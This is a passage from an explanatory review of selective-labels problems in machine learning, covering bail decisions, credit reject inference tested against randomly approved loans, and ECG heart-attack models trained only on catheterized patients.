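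Even if the statistics are right, the method has two limits. The adjustment uses each defendant's race, which the researchers say makes its legal status unclear. The second limit is that misconduct includes new arrests, which are an imperfect label for new crimes. If defendants of different races have different chances of arrest for the same behaviour, the method treats that difference as a real difference in risk.

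### How much depends on the extrapolation

There are no New York data on outcomes at release rates between the most lenient judge's rate and 100%. The few defendants whom even lenient judges detain might be much riskier than the trend suggests. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2026, first circulated in December 2025), Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth asked what can be learned from the same data without extrapolation.

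In the earlier example, a judge who releases 90% of defendants sees misconduct by 32.4 out of every 100 (36% of 90). The average risk is therefore between 32.4%, if none of the ten detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and 42.4%, if all of them would have. The same calculation gives an interval for every judge, and because each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, the true average must lie in all of these intervals. The researchers applied this method to New York and compared the result with estimates from three ways of extrapolating.

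| Estimated misconduct if the court released everyone | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds without extrapolation | 28.1% to 39.2% | 32.3% to 43.5% |
| Straight line | 33.5% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 36.2% | 42.8% |
| Local regression | 35.0% | 43.6% |

The bounds are wide. For Black defendants, those in jail would be slightly less risky than those released at the lower bound, and about twice as risky at the upper bound. The local regression estimate is slightly above the upper bound, though well within sampling error. The data alone therefore don't rule out a much smaller correction for Black defendants than the one Arnold and colleagues used.

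Other conclusions depend less on the extrapolation. In earlier work, Arnold and colleagues found that the judges themselves released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. This gap was 4.3 to 5.4 points under the three extrapolations, and Kolesár and colleagues put it at between 4.0 and 8.2. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 9.6 points, so it excludes zero without any assumption about the shape of the curve.

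Studies that compare judges are often criticized for assuming monotonicity, which means that any defendant whom one judge releases would also be released by every more lenient judge. Judges would then agree on who is riskiest and differ only in how much risk they accept. Statistical tests often reject this assumption, and judges who sit on panels visibly disagree about the same cases. But neither contraction nor Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation requires monotonicity. Kolesár and colleagues prove that assuming monotonicity wouldn't narrow their bounds, because a detained defendant's misconduct is zero by definition.

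Disagreement between judges matters more for modest reforms. If the city told the strictest 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%, the stricter judges might release people whom no judge currently lets go, and the records contain no outcomes for them. Without further assumptions, the misconduct rate among the additional people released could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. To narrow this range, the researchers limited how often judges could disagree, using data on panels of appeal judges in São Paulo. The range became 45% to 58% for Black defendants and 36% to 77% for white defendants. These figures depend on the assumption that bail judges in New York disagree about as much as appeal judges in Brazil. If the city instead moved cases to its most lenient judges, researchers could predict the rate directly from those judges' existing records, at about 53% for Black defendants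 and 57% for white defendants.

Bounds can also help a court choose between algorithms whose exact accuracy it doesn't know. Suppose two algorithms differ only on 100 defendants with similar records. Judges released 90 of them, and 60 committed misconduct. An algorithm that detains all 100 makes between 30 and 40 mistakes, depending on how the ten whom judges detained would have behaved if released, while one that releases all 100 makes between 60 and 70. The algorithm that detains them makes fewer mistakes in every case, so it is the better choice if the court considers a needless detention as bad as a mistaken release. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply similar reasoning to accuracy and fairness together, with no restriction on how judges select defendants. They measure fairness by how equally an algorithm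 treats two groups overall, which they can calculate without knowing outcomes. If the data rule out the possibility that a current algorithm offers the best available trade-off, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper, first circulated in June 2026, is still preliminary and doesn't yet apply the method to real cases.

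### Judges with other aims

All of these comparisons treat release as a prediction problem, but a judge may knowingly release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose a job or custody of a child. Another judge may detain someone who would reliably come to court but might hurt a witness. Both decisions would look like errors if judged only by a model's predictions of missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these possibilities in simulations. Releasing people by predicted risk of failure to appear also reduced every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, and the court could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in detention. These results address the objection about violence fairly well, but not the one about jobs and families, because the files contain little information about how detention harms the defendant.

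Judges also set bail amounts and release conditions. If lenient judges set these differently, some of the difference in misconduct between judges comes from those choices, which would bias both contraction and extrapolation. Kolesár and colleagues' bounds are robust to hidden information about defendants, but they also assume that judges affect misconduct only through release, so they are not robust to differences in bail or conditions.

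Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 cases from a randomized trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision about bail from electronic files, without hearing from defendants, lawyers or prosecutors. The researchers obtained the material in front of the judge, including the charges and the police officer's written account of the arrest. They used an open language model, Llama 3, to convert the written accounts into numbers. If these numbers preserve whatever influenced the judge, release decisions depend only on recorded information and weighting is valid.

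The trial randomized whether the judge saw a widely used risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. By the paper's counts, judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 23.6% when they did. The score did distinguish between defendants. Among people whom judges released without seeing it, 9.8% of those with a recommendation of release had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 17.4% of the rest.

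Randomizing the advice shows how it affects judges' decisions. Because bail itself wasn't randomized, Imai and colleagues still have to assume that their data contain everything relevant that the judge knew in order to estimate what a person who had to post bail would have done if released without bail. This assumption is much more plausible in Utah than in New York, where judges question defendants in person. But a judge may remember a defendant from an earlier case, and a language model's summary of an arrest may omit a relevant detail. Positivity is also a concern, since judges rarely waived bail when the score-based advice was against it.

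The Utah researchers raise another problem that complete records would not solve. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but a court also needs to know whether bail would change that behaviour. Some people would commit an offence either way, and for others cash bail might make an offence more likely. Even a perfect prediction of misconduct after release doesn't separate these groups from the people whose offences bail would prevent.

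### Using cases on which experts agree

Differences between judges provide no information about defendants whom every judge detains. For these cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' agreement to infer the missing label. A developer first estimates how likely experts are to select each kind of case. Where experts almost always make the same decision, the developer fills in the outcome it implies and trains the model on both these cases and the observed ones. In a bail court, the developer would label people whom nearly every judge would detain as having committed misconduct. In the Allegheny County child-welfare data, the developer would label reports that nearly every call worker would screen out as involving children who did not need placement outside the home.

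This method lets a model learn some of what experts know about cases that never produce an outcome. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* points out that it assumes consistent rejection implies a bad outcome. Judges may agree because they share a prejudice, which the method would then turn into training labels. They may also agree because the law requires detention. A New Hampshire defendant who must stay in jail on a murder charge might have attended every hearing if released.

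De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend training on the filled-in labels only when there is reason to believe the agreement comes from expertise. Otherwise they suggest using the labels only in evaluation, to find cases where a model contradicts a near-unanimous human judgment. Someone has to examine those cases, because a disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the experts are wrong. In New York the method might add few labels among the defendants with the highest predicted risk, since judges released almost half of them.

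## Loan approvals: testing corrections against randomly granted credit

Lenders see repayment only from the applicants they approve. Unlike bail courts, they can learn how the others would repay by approving some of the applicants they would otherwise reject, chosen at random. At least two lenders have done something like this, and their data show how well the standard corrections work.

Most consumer lenders use a scorecard, a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default, and reject anyone above a cutoff. They then train the next scorecard on the loans that the last one approved. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with three or more missed payments on their credit record. Among accepted applicants, the default rate is 4% for people with no missed payments, 6% for those with one and 8% for those with two. A straight line through these figures predicts 10% for people with three.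 If the true rate is 25%, the lender can't detect the error from its own records, even with a held-out test, because they include no loans to such people.

Reject inference is the credit industry's name for methods that use data on rejected applicants to correct a scorecard. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a field still split after decades of research, with some attributing any benefit to chance and others expecting moderate gains.

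### The standard corrections

The simplest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter, which assumes that the old scorecard rejected only people who would have defaulted. If 30% of them would have repaid, 30% of these labels are wrong, and the next scorecard learns to repeat the old one's decisions.

Other methods use a model to label rejected applicants. In hard cutoff augmentation, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejects, and labels each reject as a default if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold such as 50%. This assumes that the pattern among accepted applicants also holds among rejects. In the example above, the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone with three missed payments, so all rejects in that group would enter the training data as repaid, which makes the error worse.

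Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and labels a randomly chosen share of each band as defaults. If 10% of accepted applicants in a band default, an analyst who thinks rejected applicants are twice as risky labels 20% of those in the band as defaults. This works if the multiplier is right, but the analyst can't estimate it from the accepted applicants' records.

Importance weighting counts an accepted applicant five times if they had a 20% chance of approval. As before, it requires that approval depended only on recorded information and that every applicant had some chance of approval (positivity). Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, point out that the method fails when a lender follows its scorecard exactly. Each applicant's chance of approval is then either 100% or zero, so no accepted applicant can represent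 the rejected ones.

Heckman's method, which allows for selection on unrecorded information, uses two equations:

Approve if f(X) + u > 0

Default if g(X) + v > 0

Here u and v stand for everything unrecorded that affects approval and default. The method assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, and estimates their correlation, ρ. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the average of v among accepted applicants with inputs X is

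ρ × λ, where λ = φ(f(X)) / Φ(f(X))

and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative probability. For people whose file gave them a 90% chance of approval, λ is about 0.2. For those with a 10% chance, it is about 1.75. People approved despite a weak file usually had something else in their favour, such as a good interview, so they may default less often than rejected applicants with the same file. The second equation allows for this. The version for yes-or-no outcomes is called the bivariate probit.

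In practice the method also needs something that affects approval but not repayment, such as a temporary shortage of funds at one branch. Without it, the correction depends heavily on the assumed normal curve. Banasik and Crook describe another way the method can fail. Suppose the old scorecard used court judgments for debt, but the new one doesn't have them. The accepted sample is then misleading, but if the lender followed the old scorecard exactly, approval has no unexplained part u, so the method cannot correct for this.

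### Random loans in Spain

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods on microloans that the online lender Monedo issued in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The data cover 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 rejected ones, and 1,967 whom Monedo approved at random without scoring them. Each record has 2,409 inputs, from income and credit history to the time the applicant took to fill in the form. A borrower counts as defaulting after falling behind on payments for at least three months in a row. The default rate was 39% among accepted applicants and 66% in the random sample.

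These numbers are not quite consistent. The file implies that Monedo accepted 69% of applicants. If 39% of those defaulted, the overall default rate could be at most 58%, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. The paper gives a historical acceptance rate of 20–40%, which is compatible with an overall default rate of 66%. The file therefore probably omits many rejected applicants, or the random loans went to unusually risky applicants.

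The researchers trained a scorecard with each method and tested it on the random sample. The last column shows the default rate among the applicants each scorecard rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Enter all rejects as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label rejects by credit-bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
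| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman, bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman, two-step with boosted trees | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the older methods made little difference or did harm. Even the small gain from weighting is overstated, because the table shows the best of ten versions, and six of the ten led to a higher default rate than no weights. Heckman's method probably did poorly because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which left little room for unrecorded influences on the decisions. In simulations, it beat the researchers' own method only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

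That method, bias-aware self-learning (BASL), labels only a few rejects:

1. Discard the rejects that look least like accepted applicants.
2. Draw 30% of the rest at random and score them with a logistic regression trained on accepted applicants.
3. Label the safest 1% as repaid and the riskiest 2% as defaults.
4. Add them to the training data and train the scorecard, a set of boosted decision trees.
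5. Repeat up to five times, stopping when the scorecard's estimated performance no longer improves.

BASL reduced the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. Ordinary self-labelling, without these precautions, left it at 23.9%.

Model-made labels contain no new information about who repays. They probably help because logistic regression extends trends beyond the range of accepted applicants, which decision trees can't do, and trees trained on its labels learn those trends. Switching to logistic regression for the labelling step brought the largest single gain in AUC, which supports this explanation. But if risk rises more steeply beyond the cutoff, as in the missed-payments example, trees trained with BASL will learn the wrong trend.

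The full loss from training on accepted applicants can't be measured at Monedo, because the rejected applicants' outcomes are unknown. In a simulation where 70% of applicants would default and the lender accepted 15%, training on accepted applicants raised the default rate by 6 percentage points, and BASL reversed about a quarter of that increase.

The gain at Monedo is also less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2 points come from averaging 100 results from the same 1,967 borrowers, and reusing them adds no information about other borrowers. With about 600 approved loans, a default rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points from chance alone. Comparing two scorecards on the same people is more precise, but a second random sample would be the best check.

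### The larger error comes from testing

Testing on accepted applicants did more damage than training on them. In the simulation, it predicted a default rate of 1.4% for a scorecard whose true rate was 21%. At Monedo, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points in the default rate and 0.12 in the AUC.

Kozodoi and colleagues propose a method called Bayesian evaluation, which includes rejected applicants in the test. Suppose a new scorecard would approve 40 people. The old scorecard approved 30 of them, of whom three defaulted. It rejected the other ten and gave each a 40% chance of default. A test on only the 30 accepted applicants gives a default rate of 10%. Bayesian evaluation randomly draws an outcome for each of the ten, with a 40% chance of default, calculates the default rate among all 40, and averages over many draws. The result is (3 + 4) / 40 = 17.5%. If the ten actually had a 60%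 chance of default, the true rate would be 22.5%, but 17.5% would still be closer than 10%.

At Monedo, this reduced the typical error to 1.3 points in the default rate and 0.01 in the AUC. Weighting the test data left errors of 3.2 points and 0.13. A version of the doubly robust estimator, which works well with random tax audits, was off by 11.7 points in the default rate, partly because it had to predict outcomes for rejects when none had been observed.

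Bayesian evaluation still depends on the old scores being roughly right for rejected applicants. In the simulation, its typical error was 9.3 points, which is less than half the error from testing on accepted applicants but still large. A lender without randomly granted loans wouldn't know whether its own error was closer to 1 point or 9.

The researchers estimated profits for an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, with half the debt lost after a default. By their formula, BASL adds about $3.90 per loan over ignoring rejects. (The $2.97 they published matches the gain over weighting.) Using Bayesian evaluation to choose an acceptance rate adds up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. The paper also reports a gain of $29.27, which is more than that maximum. By either figure, a lender about to change its acceptance rate gains much more from better evaluation than from better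 training.

### When reject inference adds nothing

Banasik and Crook had data from a lender that occasionally accepted virtually everyone and recorded whom it would normally have rejected. Models trained only on the normally accepted applicants predicted everyone's repayment just as well as models trained on all applicants, so there was nothing to correct. This lender normally accepted two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those were bad payers, which gave the models plenty of defaults to learn from. In earlier studies, the researchers imposed stricter artificial cutoffs and found modest room for improvement. The bivariate probit achieved only a little of that improvement, and weighting made predictions worse.

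*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) casts doubt on corrections for unrecorded information. It re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which made 4,000 loans and recorded 169 defaults. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, relied on a "shadow variable", a trait that predicts repayment but has no further effect on approval once repayment and the other traits are known. Heckman's method needs the reverse. The earlier analysis used the number of months at the current address, which had almost no effect on approval but also had almost no relation to repayment. It estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times as high for good payers as for bad payers with the same recorded traits. Bücker's new range for that ratio is 1.6 to about 630,000.

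None of the other 12 traits would have worked. Lenders use whatever helps them predict repayment, so a trait that is useful for the correction will usually have influenced approval too. Weighting was also difficult, because the bank accepted only 6.5% of new customers, compared with 63.4% of existing ones. One accepted applicant had to represent 307 applicants, and the 4,000 loans gave estimates only as precise as 342 equally weighted loans would.

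Bücker found no usable shadow variable in the public records of Lending Club, an American loan platform, either. Researchers often test reject inference on such records, but *Hidden Tails* (2026) warns that Lending Club recorded loan amounts differently for rejected and accepted applicants. The file lists the amount a rejected applicant requested, but it may list a smaller amount that the company approved for an accepted one. Some apparent differences between the groups may therefore come from record-keeping.

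Common performance measures can also hide the harm. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, simulated ten rounds of lending in which a model chose the borrowers and then learned from the results. In one dataset, 22% of the population would default. Leaving rejected applicants out of the training data lowered its default rate to 17.1%, while labelling them with the model's own predictions raised it to 26.8%. Yet using the model's predictions as labels gave the highest accuracy of the seven strategies in every experiment, higher even than training on everyone's true outcomes. Two other methods kept the rate near 22%, but the overall rate can be correct even when the wrong people are labelled as defaulters.

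Some recent work has no repayment outcomes for rejected applicants. *AI-BAAM* (2025) used a model trained on approved small businesses in Malaysia to score 264 rejected applicants, and treated the results as evidence that the model would extend to new kinds of borrower. Without those outcomes, the scores can show only that the model agrees with past decisions.

### What random approvals cost

On the loan terms above, a repaid loan earns about $65 and a default loses about $155, so lending breaks even at a default rate of about 30%. Suppose a lender rejects 5,000 people just above its cutoff every six months. Its scorecard predicts that 20% of them would default, but the lender suspects that the true rate is 40%. It could keep rejecting them all, lend to 200 chosen at random and wait six months for the results, or lend to them all now.

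| True default rate | Reject all | Lend to 200 by lot | Lend to all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $4,200 profit | $105,000 profit |
| 40% | $0 | $4,600 loss | $115,000 loss |

Compared with rejecting everyone, the trial risks $4,600 for the chance to discover a business worth $210,000 a year. Two hundred loans are enough to tell the two rates apart, since the lender would expect 40 defaults at a 20% rate and 80 at 40%. Compared with lending to everyone, the trial saves about $110,000 if the rate is 40% but gives up about $101,000 if it is 20%, so it is the better choice if the two rates are equally likely. A lender who is 60% sure that the scorecard is right would earn more on average by lending to everyone, but could lose much more.

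Sampling all applicants, as Monedo did, is more expensive. On the same terms, a lender would lose about $158,000 on 1,967 loans with a 66% default rate, and would need about 40,000 later loans to recover that from BASL's gain alone. But the lender can also use the sample to test any scorecard at any cutoff, and would recover the loss sooner if this prevented a bad choice. For example, labeling all rejected applicants as defaults would cost about $17 per loan, so avoiding that mistake would cover the loss after about 9,500 loans. None of these figures includes the harm to borrowers who take on debts they can't repay.

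Lenders also have cheaper options. In Scarone's simulations, approving 2–5% of rejects was enough to show how far the training data had drifted from the population. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) tests ways of choosing the rejects whose outcomes would be most useful for training the model. If the lender chooses these rejects at random with known probabilities, it can still weight the results to represent everyone it might have chosen, as with tax audits.

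Lenders can also look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia studied this practice with US credit-bureau records in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* and found that ignoring rejects significantly affected forecast accuracy. The lender doesn't have to make any bad loans to get these data, but repayment to another company is a proxy label. The other loan may have been smaller or had a lower interest rate, and the label is missing for people whom every lender turned down.

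## Heart attack diagnosis: models trained only on patients who were tested

Cardiac catheterization shows whether a coronary artery is blocked. A doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, injects dye and takes X-rays. Because the procedure is invasive, doctors reserve it for patients they already suspect of having a blockage, and only those patients have a definite result on file. Hospitals can't easily test patients at random, the way a lender can approve some risky applicants at random and write off the losses.

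Doctors suspect a heart attack partly from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. They also consider symptoms and the level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A doctor may order catheterization for a patient with an ordinary-looking ECG because the patient has crushing chest pain or raised troponin. If a model's only input is the ECG, doctors are choosing whom to test using information the model lacks. Doctors also choose who gets the troponin test, so the intensive-care records that Ulichney and Coston used to study models moved between hospitals contain a result only if a doctor ordered one.

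Medical statisticians have known for decades that verification bias distorts estimates of a test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes a worse consequence, in which a model learns to rank patients in the wrong order.

### Disease that the ECG does not show

Acute coronary syndrome (ACS) is a sudden fall in the blood supply to the heart muscle. Some forms are much easier to see on an ECG than others. STEMI, one type of heart attack, by definition has a characteristic ECG pattern. NSTEMI, a second type, raises troponin but may leave the ECG looking normal. In unstable angina, the muscle is short of blood but troponin doesn't show that any of it has died, and the ECG can also look normal.

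Schubert and colleagues divide the disease into a part visible in the ECG and a hidden part. In the simplest version of their argument, hidden disease occurs at the same rate π whatever a patient's ECG shows, so the ECG contains no information about it. If doctors tested everyone, hidden disease would make the model's predictions less certain but wouldn't bias them.

Selective testing changes this. Among patients with the same ECG, let a be the chance of a test for those with hidden disease and b the chance for those without it. By Bayes' rule,

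Odds of hidden disease among the tested = π / (1 − π) × a / b

Odds of hidden disease among the untested = π / (1 − π) × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same nearly normal ECG and 5% of them have hidden disease. Doctors use symptoms to decide whom to test, and they test 90% of the patients with hidden disease (45 of 50) and 10% of the rest (95 of 950). The rate of hidden disease is then 45 / 140, or 32%, among the tested patients and 5 / 860, or 0.6%, among the untested.

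Now take 1,000 patients with a clearly abnormal ECG, of whom 5% again have hidden disease. Doctors test 90% of all these patients, whatever their symptoms, so a equals b and the rate of disease is 5% among both the tested and the untested.

Among tested patients, 32% of those with nearly normal ECGs have hidden disease, compared with 5% of those with abnormal ones. A model trained on these patients learns that a nearly normal ECG is a sign of hidden disease, although the two are unrelated in the population. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. The ECG and the symptoms both influence who gets tested, so restricting the data to tested patients creates a correlation between them.

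### When the ranking reverses

The false signal works against the real one from visible disease. Suppose 2% of patients with the nearly normal ECG and 20% of those with the abnormal one have visible disease, and nobody has both kinds of disease. Doctors test patients with visible disease at the same rate as healthy patients with the same ECG.

| ECG | Tested | Diseased among the tested | Untested | Diseased among the untested |
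|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly normal | 140 | 47 (34%) | 860 | 23 (2.7%) |
| Clearly abnormal | 900 | 225 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

The model correctly learns the rates among tested patients, 34% for the nearly normal ECG and 25% for the abnormal one, so it ranks the nearly normal ECG as more dangerous. Among untested patients, the risk with the abnormal ECG is about nine times the risk with the nearly normal one.

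Write h for the rate of hidden disease among tested patients and v for the rate of visible disease, with L for the nearly normal ECG and H for the abnormal one. If the rate of visible disease is about the same among tested patients as in the population, the ranking reverses when

h(L) − h(H) > v(H) − v(L)

In the example, the left side is 32 − 5 = 27 percentage points and the right side is 20 − 2 = 18. If 30% of patients with the abnormal ECG had visible disease, the right side would be 30 − 2 = 28 points, just enough for the model to get the order right.

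Schubert and colleagues simulated the effect with a continuous signal ranging from low to high risk. Hidden disease made up 70% of all cases, and they varied how strongly testing depended on the signal and on a clinical sign of hidden disease. With random testing, the model's ranking of untested patients was informative. A little over halfway from random to fully targeted testing, the ranking became worse than chance (an AUC below 0.5), and with fully targeted testing its AUC was 0.38. They calculated the scores from the true probabilities among tested patients, so even unlimited data on those patients would not have prevented the reversal. A score for visible disease alone remained informative.

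In the simulation with fully targeted testing, the reversal began when hidden disease made up 35–40% of cases. By the simulation's formulas, that means at least one patient in ten had hidden disease, and few emergency departments are likely to see that much. But real doctors are also far more selective than the simulated ones, who tested more than 60% of patients even under the fully targeted policy.

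### Why weighting on the ECG fails

Importance weighting can give the tested sample the same mix of ECGs as the untested population but, as with the shops visited on tips, it doesn't change the rates within each ECG group. Each tested patient gets a weight of (1 − e) / e, where e is the chance of a test for someone with the same ECG. In the example, the weight is 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6.1, for the nearly normal ECG and 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, for the abnormal one. After weighting, the rates in the two groups are still 34% and 25%.

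The weights work if they also account for the symptoms. Suppose everyone with hidden disease reports a specific chest pain, nobody else does, and the file records it. Among patients with the nearly normal ECG, those with the pain had a 90% chance of being tested and get a weight of 1/9, while those without it had a 10% chance and get a weight of 9. The 45 tested patients with hidden disease now count as 5, the two with visible disease as 18 and the 93 healthy ones as 837. The weighted disease rate is 23 / 860, or 2.7%, which is exactly the rate among the untested.

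The simulation gave the same result. Weighting on the ECG signal alone left the AUC among untested patients at 0.378, the same as without weights. Weighting by the true chance of a test, which also depended on the clinical sign, raised it to 0.638. The model still predicted from the ECG signal alone, since the sign was needed only to calculate the weights.

Training on visible disease alone, without weights, also gave 0.638. The model's probabilities were less accurate than those from the correct weights because they left out hidden cases. This approach requires labels that distinguish types of disease, while weighting requires a record of whatever made the doctors order the test, and a hospital may have only one of these.

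### Tested and untested patients in Boston

Schubert and colleagues looked for the effect in real patients, using data from emergency visits to Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The data include 4,818 ECGs from patients who had a catheterization within ten days, and 102,925 from patients who had neither a catheterization nor a stress test in that time.

They took three ECG foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many recordings, and trained them further on the catheterized patients. The label was whether a patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, a proxy for ACS. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770.

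Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers used major adverse cardiac events within 30 days as a proxy for missed disease. Among these patients, the three models had AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478. The worst model scored a random patient who had an event lower than a random patient who didn't about 62% of the time. A hospital that used it to find overlooked patients would do worse than if it chose patients at random. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.619, but nobody could tell from the catheterized patients' records that it needed reversing.

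### Results by type of disease

The researchers then trained separate models for each type of ACS on a second dataset, from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where all 18,909 patients had a catheterization. They also included occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a newer category for heart attacks in which an artery is acutely blocked, whether or not the ECG meets the criteria for STEMI. They tested how well each model predicted its own type of ACS in Chongqing, and then how well it predicted stents or surgery and later cardiac events in Boston.

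| Training target | Same target, Chongqing | Stent or surgery, tested in Boston | Later events, tested in Boston | Later events, untested in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| OMI | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any ACS | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

A developer with only the catheterized patients' treatment records would choose the model for any ACS, since it has the highest AUC in the third column. Among untested patients, that model was almost useless because events were common at its lowest and highest scores and rarer in the middle. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned both real signs of a heart attack and a false association with normal ECGs. The OMI model did much better, with events in 2.7% of the untested patients in its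 lowest-scoring tenth and 30.5% of those in its highest. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

The results for unstable angina probably overstate the effect of selective testing. About 15% of the Chongqing recordings came from patients with a heart attack, and the unstable angina model treated all of these as negative cases. It could therefore correctly learn that signs of a heart attack mean "not unstable angina", and rank the patients in most danger last even if doctors had tested everyone. The model also ranked later events in the wrong order among catheterized patients, which supports this explanation.

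The model for any ACS doesn't have this problem, because heart attacks count as positive cases. Its AUC for later events was 0.573 among catheterized patients and 0.517 among untested ones, so it was less accurate for untested patients, but its ranking did not reverse. This is the fairest comparison in the table, since the outcome is the same in both groups. For the three models trained in Boston, the main comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, so part of the drop in AUC may come from using events instead of treatment as the outcome.

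Later events are also an imperfect label for missed ACS. Some patients recover from a missed case without an event, and others have an event for a different reason. Among untested patients, death followed 4.6% of visits within 30 days, not far below the 5.4% for catheterized patients. Some untested patients may have been too ill for catheterization, and their ECGs may have reflected their other illnesses. The dataset's exclusion rules removed some such patients, and the three Boston models did no better than chance at predicting deaths or events with raised troponin. None of these outcomes can show how many untested patients had a blocked artery.

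The results still support the researchers' advice to choose a target that can be detected from the model's inputs, or to add symptoms and blood tests to those inputs. With the first option, a model trained on OMI can find patients whose ECGs show signs of a blocked artery, but a low score can't rule out unstable angina.

### Doctors who test too many and too few

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who also worked on the ECG study, used predicted heart attack risk to examine doctors' testing decisions. They found that doctors tested many patients whom a model could identify as low-risk but left some high-risk patients untested.

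The evidence for overtesting is more direct, because every tested patient has a result. If tested patients with low predicted risk rarely turn out to have a blockage, the tests were of little use to them.

Undertesting is harder to prove, because a doctor may have had a good reason not to test a patient who looks high-risk in the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what later happened to untested patients who looked high-risk, and found that they often had serious cardiac events, including death. They also compared patients who arrived during shifts that tested more often with patients who arrived during shifts that tested less often. Which shift a patient gets is largely a matter of chance, like which judge a defendant gets. This comparison also pointed to undertesting of high-risk patients.

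In their study, patients the model rated high-risk went on to have more events, the opposite of what happened with the Boston ECG models. One likely reason is that their model used much more of the medical record, including the patient's complaint on arrival. A model that has more of the information the doctor had is less likely to pick up a false signal from the doctor's choice of whom to test. They also found that doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, so a model that copied testing decisions would repeat the error.

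### Groups tested at different rates

Training only on tested patients discards most of a hospital's records, so many developers instead label every untested patient as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies how this affects models when doctors test some groups more than others. The paper calls this difference in testing rates disparate censorship, and distinguishes it from undertesting, where patients with the same risk have different chances of being tested. A group with less disease might reasonably be tested less, but patients with the same risk should be equally likely to get a test.

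Labelling untested patients as healthy makes an undertested group look healthier than it is. If doctors follow a model trained on these labels, they will test that group even less, and its recorded disease rate will fall further.

Leaving group membership out of the model doesn't always help. Suppose an input sorts patients into a moderate-risk band, where 20% are ill, and a high-risk band, where 40% are ill. Group A makes up 90% of the moderate band, and Group B makes up 90% of the high band. Within each band, both groups have the same risk.

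| Testing policy | Recorded rate, moderate band | Recorded rate, high band |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% | 40% |
| All of A, a quarter of B | 18.5% | 13% |
| A quarter of A, all of B | 6.5% | 37% |

If doctors undertest Group B, the records list most of the sick patients in the high band as healthy, and the model ranks the bands in the wrong order. If doctors undertest Group A, the model still ranks them correctly, but its predicted risks are too low.

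Chang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in simulations. Undertesting the higher-risk group created a gap in the model's accuracy between groups, but undertesting the lower-risk group changed the gap very little. They also proved that no gap arises if the two groups have the same inputs and the same risk at each input, because the model then can't distinguish them. Even when the model is equally accurate for both groups, the undertested group still has more missed diagnoses.

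Even if the relation between inputs and disease differs between groups, the model can still rank patients correctly within each group if doctors miss only the cases with the lowest risk. This condition is unlikely to hold when symptoms differ between groups. For instance, heart attack symptoms can differ between women and men, and doctors who look for the symptoms typical of men may miss some of the women at greatest risk.

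*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and white patients were tested in the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals, matching visits by age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. Before matching, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients at the Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, had a complete blood count. After matching, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%, so most of the gap reflected differences in who came to the hospital and why.

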